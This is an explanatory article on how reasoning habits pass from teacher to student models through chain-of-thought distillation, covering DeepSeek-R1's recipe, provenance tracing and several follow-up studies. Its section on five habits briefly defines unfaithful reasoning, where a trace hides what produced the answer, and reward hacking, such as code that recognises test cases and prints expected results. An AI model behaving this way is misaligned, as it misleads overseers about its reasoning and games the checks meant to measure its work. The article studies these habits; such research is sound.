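# Inheritance of reasoning habits when chain-of-thought traces are distilled across model families

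## How reasoning traces are passed from one model family to another

Chain-of-thought distillation trains one language model, the student, on step-by-step reasoning written by another, the teacher. The two often come from different companies. In January 2025, DeepSeek released six students made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. Such training passes on skill at mathematics and programming. It may also pass on reasoning habits, which are recurring ways of reasoning that the problem does not require, such as checking an easy sum four times.

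A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out its working before it answers. The working is the reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, and a pair of markers usually separates it from the answer. Suppose a shop sells pens at three for £2 and takes 10% off orders over £8, and someone asks a reasoning model what twelve pens cost. The trace might run:

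> Twelve pens is four packs of three, so 4 × £2 = £8. Ten per cent off makes £7.20. Wait, let me check the condition. The discount is for orders over £8, and this order comes to exactly £8, so it doesn't apply. The price is £8.

Here the model checked its work and changed its answer. Without the extra sentences, it would have answered £7.20. On harder problems, the working runs to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the six students, compares two models on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved 61.8% of them and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. The models also differ in other ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the length of their working.

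*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) describes the two stages in which developers typically build a reasoning model. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example traces and answers token by token. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. Traces grow longer during this stage. Distillation lets a smaller model skip reinforcement learning, because the teacher has already been through it and its traces can serve as the examples for the smaller model's fine-tuning.

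### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

Most research on inherited reasoning habits uses DeepSeek's student models or copies its method for making them. The January 2025 paper outlines the method, and the later version, peer-reviewed for *Nature*, adds the details.

DeepSeek's researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained on a very large body of text. They applied reinforcement learning directly, rewarding only correct answers and adherence to the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, developed habits that nobody had written into its training data. The researchers tracked the frequency of ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that it rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read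 and mixed languages.

To make R1's traces more readable than R1-Zero's, DeepSeek collected a few thousand examples to start R1's training. Human annotators rewrote R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more traces to match, and people checked the output. The team wanted first-person traces that begin by making sense of the problem and then reflect and verify. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". The researchers warn that this vivid style mostly reflects their own engineering and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence. A student model trained on R1's traces therefore learns a style shaped by both reinforcement learning and editorial choices.

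After fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on these examples, the team ran reinforcement learning again until progress levelled off. The model saved at that point wrote several responses to each problem, and the team kept only the correct ones as traces for training the students. The team checked correctness with fixed rules where possible and otherwise had DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, compare the response with a reference answer. It also dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. The team then added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, which it took from DeepSeek-V3's training data or generated with that model.

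The final count was 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or roughly 4.3 billion tokens in total. Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the examples but about 92% of the tokens, because their traces are longer. General examples average 1,420 tokens and code examples average 7,436.

The reasoning examples used to train the six students came from the intermediate model, though the students are usually described, loosely, as distilled from R1. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to retrain DeepSeek-V3-Base, then applied one more round of reinforcement learning to produce R1. A researcher who compares a student's habits with those of the released R1 is therefore comparing the student with a model that is closely related to its teacher but has had further training.

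The team fine-tuned each starting model on the full set for two or three passes, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per example. The scores below are average accuracies on AIME 2024, a math competition for American high-school students.

| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% |
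| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% |

The starting models differed in their earlier training as well as their family. The two smallest Qwen models had already been specialised for mathematics, and the larger Llama had already been trained to follow instructions. So if the 7B Qwen student and the 8B Llama student behave differently, family is only one possible reason.

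None of the six received any reinforcement learning from DeepSeek. The researchers expected it to improve scores substantially but left it to others, because they wanted to show what distillation could do alone. This makes the models useful for studying inheritance, since every difference between a student and its starting model arose from fine-tuning on a known kind of data. Further tests are still needed to show that a student copied a given habit from the traces.

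The team also trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no traces. This model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. Distillation also took much less compute, which explains much of its popularity.

### What the training loss counts

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss. For a question $x$ and a teacher's text $y$ of $T$ tokens, trace and answer together, the loss is

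$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the student's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's text so far. A token adds almost nothing to the sum when its probability is near 1 and a lot when its probability is small. The standard procedure leaves the question's tokens out of the sum.

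Every token of the trace has the same weight in this sum, whether or not it matters to the answer. In the pen example, the model could have left out "Wait, let me check the condition", while "exactly £8" settles the answer. Suppose that before training, the student gives "Wait" a probability of 1% and "exactly" a probability of 50% where they occur in the trace. With natural logarithms, "Wait" adds 4.6 to the loss and "exactly" adds 0.7. The pull on a token's score during training is proportional to one minus its probability, so "Wait" gets about twice the pull of "exactly". Training therefore corrects the student most strongly on mannerisms that are foreign to it, however little they contribute to the solution, and the correction weakens as the student becomes more likely to produce them.

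The formula also does not include correctness. The developer filters for it earlier by discarding traces with wrong answers, and each trace that passes is used whole in training. One of the sample traces that DeepSeek published is for a beginner's exercise in writing a Python class that stores words and looks up their definitions. The solution takes only a few lines. The word "Wait" appears three times in the trace, over capital letters, quotation marks and empty strings, but none of these hesitations changes the code. Because the final program works, the example stayed in the training data, and a student model trained on it learns the hesitations along with the program.

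By default, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's text as it stands. Developers can change this by giving some tokens more weight than others or by cutting passages before training.

In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher model answer the same questions twice, with and without a reasoning trace, and trained students on mixtures of the two kinds of answer. Once answers with traces made up more than half of the mixture, the students tended to switch abruptly to writing traces themselves. The teacher and students were all Qwen models, though of different generations.

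### What differs between families, and why text crosses over

In this literature, "family" can mean either models that descend from the same pretrained weights (those a model has after its initial training on a large body of text) or models that one developer built on one recipe. DeepSeek and Llama belong to different families in both senses. Boizard and colleagues call their teacher, Qwen3, and their students, Qwen2.5, distinct families, which is correct in the first sense. But Alibaba built both, so they may share data and methods, and a result from that pair is weaker evidence about transfer between companies.

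Model families differ most deeply in their pretrained weights. Two models of similar ability can store knowledge in quite different arrangements of numbers, and a developer cannot simply copy a habit from one set of weights to the other.

Families also differ in their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokenizer may keep "reconsider" whole where another splits it into "re" and "consider". At each step, a model outputs a list of scores, one for every token in its vocabulary. If teacher and student share a vocabulary, the student can learn to match the teacher's whole list, which carries more information than the single token the teacher chose. Silvestri and Cetin use this kind of method on the answer tokens, with a student that starts as an exact copy of its teacher. When the vocabularies differ, the lists have different lengths and their entries do not correspond, so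 the method does not work in its simple form. Different tokenizers also complicate measurement, since the same trace can be 6,000 tokens long for one model and 6,600 for another.

Starting models also differ in their earlier training. They were trained on different text, and some were already trained on mathematics or instruction following. Some may also have been trained on reasoning traces before anyone deliberately distilled such traces into them. To rule out this earlier exposure, DeepSeek's researchers repeated their reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Qwen2-Math-7B still learned to reason at length, and scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. A model can evidently develop long reasoning without a teacher, which complicates any claim that a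 student got a habit from one.

A trace can pass between model families because it is plain text. The student's own tokenizer splits it into tokens, the loss compares the student's predictions with those tokens, and training changes the student's weights in whatever way makes the text more probable. The developer needs only the text the teacher wrote, not the teacher's weights or token scores.

### Use in 2026

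Anyone can now obtain traces in bulk. DeepSeek has published the weights of R1, and Alibaba those of its larger Qwen3 models, so a developer with enough computing power can generate as many traces as needed from either. Researchers also share finished collections. Boizard and colleagues released 1.6 million pairs of answers, one with reasoning and one without, and trained five student models on them without reinforcement learning. Silvestri and Cetin describe generating such synthetic data as part of the standard pipeline for small reasoning models.

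Companies that sell access to closed models have reason to guard their traces. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw traces and showed users summaries instead. Outsiders can still try to extract the reasoning through prompts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls traces a prime target for malicious actors and counts their extraction among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. It warns that a copy may acquire a model's capabilities without its safety measures.

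In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly published an advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop, the agencies accuse these firms of using billions of tokens across millions of requests, and write that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the advisory lists which American models each firm targeted, in activity going back to late 2024. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers have said R1's success did not depend on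 training on rivals' output.

The accusation matters for the study of inheritance because Alibaba's Qwen models are the most common starting models in this research. If Alibaba did train some of them on American models' output, a habit that looks native to Qwen could have come from those American models.

### Five habits

Silvestri and Cetin, citing earlier work, note that distillation can lead students to reproduce long and unnecessary traces. This habit, verbosity, is the use of more tokens than a comparably accurate answer needs. Length is the easiest habit to measure, but researchers have also studied four others. Overthinking is continuing to reason after finding the answer or establishing that there is none, and at its worst the model never stops. Language mixing is the use, within the trace, of a language other than that of the prompt. Unfaithful reasoning is a trace that does not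 reflect what produced the answer, as when a model takes the answer from a hint and then writes a derivation that never mentions the hint. Reward hacking is meeting the test or score while failing the task it is meant to measure, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

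## What it means for a student to inherit a reasoning habit

A student that reasons like its teacher may not have learned to do so from the teacher. Both models may check their sums because checking pays off, or the student may have had the habit before it saw any of the teacher's traces. Inheritance is a claim about cause: the student has the habit because of its training on that teacher's traces. The claim holds if four conditions do:

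1. The teacher's traces show the habit.
2. The student shows it on problems outside its training data.
3. The starting model showed it less.
4. The same starting model would have turned out differently after training on a different teacher, one without the habit.

Checking that the teacher's traces contain the habit rules out side effects of the training itself, because fine-tuning can leave a model with quirks that none of its examples contain. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on chemistry traces in which a marker closes the reasoning before the answer begins. The student left the marker out of 16% of its responses, an omission it did not copy from the traces.

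Testing on new problems rules out memorised text as the explanation. A student trained on the pen question may repeat the teacher's "Wait, let me check the condition" when given that question again, which would be little evidence of how it reasons elsewhere. How new the problems have to be depends on the claim. If a student trained on competition mathematics produces the same hesitations on next year's competition problems, it has a habit of doing mathematics that way. The habit is broader if the hesitations also appear when it writes a cover letter.

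Measuring the starting model rules out habits that the student already had before distillation. The condition requires only that the starting model showed the habit less than the student does, because training can also strengthen a faint tendency. This measurement is often difficult because a model fresh from pretraining may not write a usable trace, and some developers never release their starting models.

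Changing the teacher controls for the effect of training on reasoning traces in general. Suppose a Qwen model begins to write "wait" after training on R1's traces. It may have copied the habit from R1, or it may already have had a tendency that any long traces would have drawn out. Training on a second teacher's traces can distinguish these explanations only if that teacher differs from R1 in the habit. If both teachers write "wait" in every second paragraph, both students probably will too, whichever explanation is correct.

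This test requires at least one more training run. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, ran a similar test in a preliminary study of how to detect unauthorised distillation. They trained one group of models on a teacher's traces and another only on reference answers, then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning. The two groups' scores serve as references for judging whether a suspect model trained on the traces. With Qwen2.5-7B as teacher and Llama-3.2-3B models as suspects, their method detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. Because the comparison group had no teacher, the experiment separates the effect of training on traces from that of training on answers, but it does not show whether another teacher's traces would have had the same effect.

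### Tracing each sentence to a model

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, compare each sentence a student writes with what its teacher and its starting model would probably have written in the same place. The team, from Alibaba Cloud and three universities, calls this provenance tracing. It has five steps:

1. The student answers test questions. Liu and colleagues used the AIME 2024 problems, with 16 responses to each, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with eight.
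2. A program cuts each response into sentences.
3. The teacher, the starting model and the student all read the response, and each assigns a probability to every token given the text before it.
4. The program combines each model's token probabilities into one score per sentence.
5. Two thresholds on the differences between the scores sort the sentence into one of four types.

The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is

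$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

which equals the $n$th root of their product. The product alone would make every long sentence look improbable. Averaging also allows a comparison between models whose tokenizers split the sentence differently, though only a rough one. If two models both give a whole sentence a probability of 10%, the model that splits it into four tokens scores 0.56 and the model that splits it into five scores 0.63.

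Write $p_T$ for the teacher's score, $p_S$ for the starting model's and $p_D$ for the student's after distillation. The program tries these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

- The sentence is shared if no two of the three scores differ by more than $\alpha$.
- It is a teacher sentence if $p_T - p_S > \beta$.
- It is a student sentence if $p_S - p_T > \beta$.
- Otherwise it is boosted, meaning that the teacher and the starting model roughly agree and the student's score has moved away from theirs, usually upwards.

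The name "student sentence" refers to the student before training, so such a sentence comes from what is here called the starting model.

To set $\alpha$, ten people looked at charts of the scores and marked the differences they considered negligible, which gave a rounded value of 0.1. For each student and test, the team tried several values of $\beta$ and kept the one that separated the types most cleanly, which was always between 0.1 and 0.2.

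As an example, suppose a student working on the pen problem writes "Check the condition." The three models might assign these invented probabilities:

| | Check | the | condition | . | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Student | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Liu and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.15$ for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME. With these values, the sentence is not shared, because the student's score is 0.47 above the starting model's, and it is a teacher sentence, because the teacher's score is 0.40 above the starting model's.

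A different starting model would change the result. If its score were 0.55, it would be only 0.08 below the teacher's score but 0.15 below the student's, and the program would label the sentence boosted. If its score were 0.62, all three scores would be within 0.1 of each other, and the program would label the sentence shared. If its score were 0.85, it would be well above the teacher's, and the program would label the sentence a student sentence.

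Most of the gap in the table comes from the word "Check", and a longer sentence would dilute it. Suppose "Check" opened a 20-token sentence and every model gave each of the other 19 tokens a probability of 0.9. The starting model would score 0.72, the teacher 0.85 and the student 0.86. The gap between teacher and starting model would be 0.13, below the threshold, so the sentence would count as boosted even though the teacher is 30 times as likely to begin with that word. Provenance tracing can therefore miss a one-word mannerism, such as "wait", when a long sentence follows it.

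### What the tracing found

Liu and colleagues traced three students. DeepSeek made two of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a later model made from Qwen3-8B-Base and an updated R1. Other researchers made the third, LIMO-v2, by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 800 examples from several teachers, including R1 and Alibaba's reasoning model, QwQ-32B.

On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of what the students wrote. The students did not revert to their earlier habits on the test questions, which supports the claim that their new habits carry over to new problems. Part of the boosted share comes from the method, though, because the student produced the sentences, and a model tends to give its own output a higher probability than other models give it.

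Teacher sentences cluster near the start of a response. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the starting model has not learned the marker that opens a reasoning trace, and partly because the opening sentences often analyse the question and plan the work, which may be a pattern particular to the teacher. The preceding text may also contribute, since all three models score each sentence given all the text before it. By the fiftieth sentence, the starting model has 49 examples of the new style to continue. In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that adding a few R1 traces to the prompt, without any training, made two ordinary chat models move between calculating, checking and backtracking more like R1 does. Some later sentences labelled boosted or shared may therefore reflect more of the teacher's influence than those labels suggest.

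R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is an exception to the early clustering. After about 4,000 tokens, its output is almost entirely teacher sentences. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can only handle about that much text, so the teacher is the only source for what comes later. The starting model probably also predicts any sentence poorly beyond its limit, which would raise the count of teacher sentences.

In both of DeepSeek's students, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers and boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones. But in LIMO-v2, the largest of the three, boosted sentences in the later part of responses were more common in correct answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that distillation activates patterns already present in the starting model and that not all of them help. These are correlations, and difficulty could explain some of them, because a hard problem may lead a student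 both to depart from the teacher's manner and to get the answer wrong.

The team also sorted the sentences by whether they carry out a step, reflect on earlier work, or change direction. Almost all shared sentences carry out steps. Reflection and changes of direction already appear in student sentences and are more frequent in boosted ones. These Qwen models therefore produced some checking and doubting before distillation, so attributing every "wait" to R1 would overstate what the student inherited.

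Liu and colleagues also traced a student of R1 twice, once with R1 as the teacher and once with a false teacher, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the false teacher, teacher sentences became the rarest type and student sentences were relatively frequent. The student's writing thus resembles R1's beyond what reasoning models have in common. However, the test changes only the model that scores the text. They did not train the same starting model on gpt-oss traces for comparison, so the result supports the fourth condition but does not meet it.

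### Choosing traces with more teacher sentences

If a student's gains come from teacher sentences, training on more of them should produce a better student. Liu and colleagues tested this on questions for which a teacher had written several responses. For each question, they kept the response with the most teacher sentences. There was no trained student yet, so they identified these sentences by comparing only the teacher and the starting model. They compared this method with random selection and with GRAPE, an existing method that selects the response to which the starting model assigns the highest probability. All three methods produced training sets with the same number of examples. The figures are average accuracies over four mathematics tests.

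| Teacher | Starting model | Random | GRAPE | Most teacher sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.9% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74.0% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

The gains over random choice range from 1.7 to 2.5 points. QwQ-32B and its student both come from Alibaba, so that row is weaker evidence about transfer between companies.

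Length explains much of the improvement. A long response has room for more teacher sentences, so the rule favours long responses. In the first pairing, choosing the longest response reached 57.9%, which gave 1.7 points of the 2.5-point improvement. Teacher sentences seem to add something beyond length, but less than a point on this evidence.

The experiment is more informative about inheritance than about accuracy. On AIME 2024, the student from the first pairing wrote more teacher sentences and fewer student sentences than the student trained on random choices. Both students had the same starting model, teacher and source of questions. Only the traces differed, so the result is direct evidence that changing the traces changed how the student wrote on new problems.

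### A student that copied brevity

Most research on inherited habits concerns students that write too much, but the chemistry study describes a student that writes too little. Aneesh and colleagues at Stanford University trained Qwen3-8B to predict the product of a chemical reaction from its ingredients. The teacher, Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3, wrote an explanation for each of 40,000 known reactions.

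The researchers counted phrases that signal backtracking, such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively". They compiled the list before running any prompting experiments, but have not checked it against human judgements.

| | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens | Traces with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 11.9 | 100% |
| Kimi K3's traces | 0.23 | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on them | 0.27 | 12.6% |

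The student ended up very close to its training data and far from its starting model. Two further rounds of training on the student's own output barely changed the rate, which reached 0.33. Without "wait", the starting model still produced 6.2 phrases per 1,000 tokens, so the result does not depend on that one word.

The student was tested on new reactions, and the starting model behaved very differently, so two of the four conditions are clearly met. It is less certain that the missing backtracking is Kimi K3's own habit. Kimi K3 could see the product of each reaction while it wrote, so it had little reason to backtrack. The prompt also called for a concise trace of 150 to 300 words under five fixed headings. Aneesh and colleagues name both as possible causes of the missing backtracking but did not separate their effects. They also trained the student only on the text Kimi K3 returned, not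 its internal reasoning, which may contain plenty of backtracking.

The student therefore inherited a habit found in these particular traces, which may not be a habit of Kimi K3 in general. Another teacher given the same prompt and the same access to the answer might well have written equally tidy explanations. The first condition concerns the teacher's traces because the student learns from them, and a prompt can give them habits that the teacher does not show elsewhere.

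Training changed the student's default behaviour, but the student could still backtrack. When the researchers told it that its answer was wrong, backtracking rose to 4.9 phrases per 1,000 tokens. All the tests used the same kind of chemistry question, so they do not show whether the student would still backtrack on a mathematics problem.

The effect of the copied brevity depended on the student. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%, but instructing it to think longer or consider alternatives brought no reliable gain. It often abandoned a correct answer when told the answer was wrong. The same traces raised the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 26.3% to 79.0%. Before training, that model finished its reasoning within 16,384 tokens in only 41% of its responses. Afterwards it answered within a few hundred tokens, which Aneesh and colleagues think explains part of the gain.

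### Structure and attention

Phrase counts and sentence scores both depend on wording, but a student could pick up "wait" and "let me check" while solving problems exactly as before. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared the structure of traces instead of their wording.

The ReJump method uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each trace into a tree. Every node is a partial solution, and each branch leads to a step that builds on it. The trace becomes a path through the tree, and each move along the path is either calculating something new, verifying an earlier result, or backtracking to try another route. In a manual check on mathematics problems, Gemini's first attempt was correct for 81% of R1's traces.

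Two measures compare a pair of traces. Tree similarity reflects how the models break a problem down. To calculate it, count the nodes a program must add or delete to turn one tree into the other, divide by the size of the larger tree, and subtract the result from one. Jump similarity compares how often one kind of move follows another, such as a check after a calculation. Identical patterns score 1 on both measures.

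Zeng and colleagues applied them to DeepSeek's 14B and 32B Qwen students on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The table gives each student's similarity to its starting model and to its teacher, R1.

| Student and test | Tree: starting model | Tree: teacher | Jump: starting model | Jump: teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
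| 14B, MATH-500 | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.777 | 0.878 |
| 14B, Game of 24 | 0.354 | 0.426 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.745 | 0.716 | 0.790 | 0.879 |
| 32B, Game of 24 | 0.294 | 0.435 | 0.834 | 0.893 |

The students are closer to the teacher in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is the 32B model's trees on MATH-500, and the 14B model's trees on that test are almost a tie. So on ordinary mathematics problems, the students picked up R1's rhythm of calculating and checking much more clearly than its way of dividing up a problem. MATH-500 problems usually allow only one or two routes to a solution, which leaves less room for the trees to differ.

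The share of attempted solutions that were correct often fell after distillation. The students still did better on the Game of 24 because they tried more combinations and varied them more, but on MATH-500 a student could do worse than its starting model.

ReJump covers three of the four conditions but includes no students trained on other teachers' traces. It does include QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, starting from the same line of models as the 32B student. QwQ-32B explored, verified and overthought even more than R1's student did. A Qwen model may therefore develop similar habits without R1's traces, although the two models' training differed in many other ways.

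*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) examined the inner workings of models to test whether a student comes to rely on the same sentences in a trace as its teacher. When a language model processes a token, a mechanism called attention determines how much it draws on each earlier token. Some of this mechanism's components, called attention heads, repeatedly draw on a few sentences in a trace, often plans or expressions of doubt. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, and the teacher was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, itself a student of DeepSeek's, so the traces had passed through two generations.

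The researchers gave the teacher and student the same 128 traces written by the teacher, and for each model ranked the sentences by how much attention they received from later sentences. On mathematics problems, the rank correlation between the two models rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The overlap between the models' top five sentences also rose, from 0.33 to 0.41 in mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.31 on MMLU.

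Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's key sentences. But Llama already agreed with the teacher to a large extent before distillation, which suggests a more modest reading. Presumably some sentences matter to any reader of the text. Distillation increased the agreement a little, and without a student trained on another teacher's traces, it is unclear whether R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces in particular were responsible. The experiment also measures how the student reads the teacher's traces, which may differ from how it reasons when writing its own.

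### Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1

The conditions are hardest to apply when nobody outside a company knows what its model trained on. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2025) came across such a case in *Towards Understanding the Cognitive Habits of Large Reasoning Models*. They tested 16 models for 16 habits from an educational framework for human problem-solving, such as persisting, striving for accuracy and listening with empathy. Each habit had 25 tasks that might bring it out. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether a trace showed the habit and had to quote a sentence as evidence.

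Models from the same family had similar profiles, and so did models trained on R1's traces. Alibaba's Qwen3 models also resembled R1, although Alibaba had not declared any distillation from it. On some tasks, even their traces followed similar steps. When asked to reply to a student who had stopped attending sessions, R1 and the largest Qwen3 model both produced traces that began with "First, I should acknowledge their situation", then considered offering flexibility and included a reminder to keep the tone supportive.

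Dong and colleagues propose two explanations. The two companies' models may have developed similar habits independently, because both companies used a similar form of reinforcement learning, perhaps on similar problems. Alternatively, Alibaba's pretraining text, gathered from the internet, may have included output from earlier models. Deliberate but undeclared distillation is also possible. The habits could also have a common source. If the US agencies' September 2026 accusations are right, both companies trained on the output of American models.

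R1 shows the habits and Qwen3 shows them on new tasks, but the other two of the four conditions are harder to check. Comparing Qwen3 with its starting model could miss the inheritance, because the starting model would already have the habits if its pretraining data included R1's text. Changing the teacher would mean rebuilding Qwen3 without any text from R1, which only Alibaba could do. The habits are also weak evidence of copying, since they are useful and good problem-solvers might develop them anyway. A shared quirk with no use would be stronger evidence.

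Attribution tools offer indirect evidence, because they work on finished models. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tests one on models of known origin: two of DeepSeek's Qwen students, their starting models, and 12 models that others made by training those students further. The tool traced both students and all 12 descendants to R1, but did not trace either starting model to it. Ten of the descendants were not trained on any more of R1's output, so its signature can survive a good deal of later training.

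*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares two models of unknown origin, QwQ-32B and R1, each with an earlier model from the same developer. The results raise the possibility that Alibaba trained QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, on output from R1, released that January. Influence may also have run in the other direction. The method ranked QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba had released two months before R1, near the top of the list of possible teachers for R1, along with OpenAI's o1.

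## What carries a habit across model families

DeepSeek's Qwen students took on R1's rhythm of calculating and checking without receiving any of R1's weights. The text of the traces is the obvious carrier, and the case for it rests on three premises:

1. The habit shows in the words of the trace.
2. Training rewards the student for predicting those words.
3. A student of any family can learn to predict them.

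If all three are true, choosing a student from another family does not remove the habit. Families may still differ in how well they copy a habit, and a student that writes the teacher's words may reach its answers differently from the teacher.

Some habits show more fully in the text of a trace than others. Verbosity, overthinking and language mixing are visible whatever their cause, as when a trace drifts from English into Chinese. Unfaithful reasoning is harder to see, because an invented derivation can read exactly like a real one. Reward hacking is partly visible. A program that prints the expected test results appears in the text, but a teacher's tendency to write one may leave no obvious sign in traces where the opportunity never came up. The first premise therefore needs separate evidence for unfaithful reasoning and reward hacking.

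The second premise follows from the loss, which counts every token of the trace. How closely the student matches the teacher has to be measured experimentally. When Qwen3-8B trained on Kimi K3's chemistry explanations, its rate of backtracking came very close to Kimi K3's. That result covers only one student, and testing the third premise requires students from several families.

### Imitating R1's manner with GPT-4o

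In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) trained students from three model families on two sets of traces. R1 wrote one set, and GPT-4o, which has no special training in long reasoning, wrote the other by imitating a reasoning model's style.

Lippmann and Yang analysed about 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model to find out what GPT-4o should imitate. In these traces, the model usually framed the problem, explored possible solutions, checked the results and combined them. It moved between these stages with phrases the researchers call pivots. "Wait" signals that the model has noticed an error, "Let me check" begins a verification, "What if" introduces another approach, and "Now I see how" connects ideas. At least three of these four kinds of pivot appeared in 96.1% of the traces.

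The prompt for GPT-4o described the stages, listed example pivots and told the model to backtrack as much as possible. Both teachers worked on questions from mathematics, science, logic and programming, with up to five attempts per question. Lippmann and Yang kept only traces with correct answers, dropped very short ones and cut the R1 set to match the size of the GPT-4o set, which left 18,242 examples in each.

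They also made two comparison sets. One contained the GPT-4o traces, altered to end in wrong answers from GPT-4o-mini. The other contained the questions and correct answers from the R1 set, without traces. The students were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral's Ministral 8B, all of which could already follow instructions. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Student | Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
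|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 36.4 | 6.7 | 26.3 |
| | R1 traces | 68.4 | 23.3 | 31.3 |
| | GPT-4o imitations | 64.2 | 16.7 | 29.3 |
| | Imitations with wrong answers | 48.2 | 10.0 | 28.4 |
| | Answers only | 40.6 | 6.7 | 26.9 |
| Ministral 8B | None | 52.8 | 10.0 | 28.8 |
| | R1 traces | 78.2 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| | GPT-4o imitations | 77.0 | 33.3 | 34.8 |
| | Imitations with wrong answers | 62.8 | 20.0 | 29.9 |
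| | Answers only | 56.2 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 76.8 | 16.7 | 49.0 |
| | R1 traces | 89.0 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| | GPT-4o imitations | 83.4 | 46.7 | 53.0 |
| | Imitations with wrong answers | 80.2 | 26.7 | 51.3 |
| | Answers only | 78.8 | 20.0 | 49.8 |

On MATH-500, the imitations produced 87% of the improvement that R1's traces did for Llama, 95% for Ministral and 54% for Qwen. The AIME scores are less precise because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Llama and Qwen each solved two fewer problems with the imitations than with R1's traces, and Ministral solved the same number with both.

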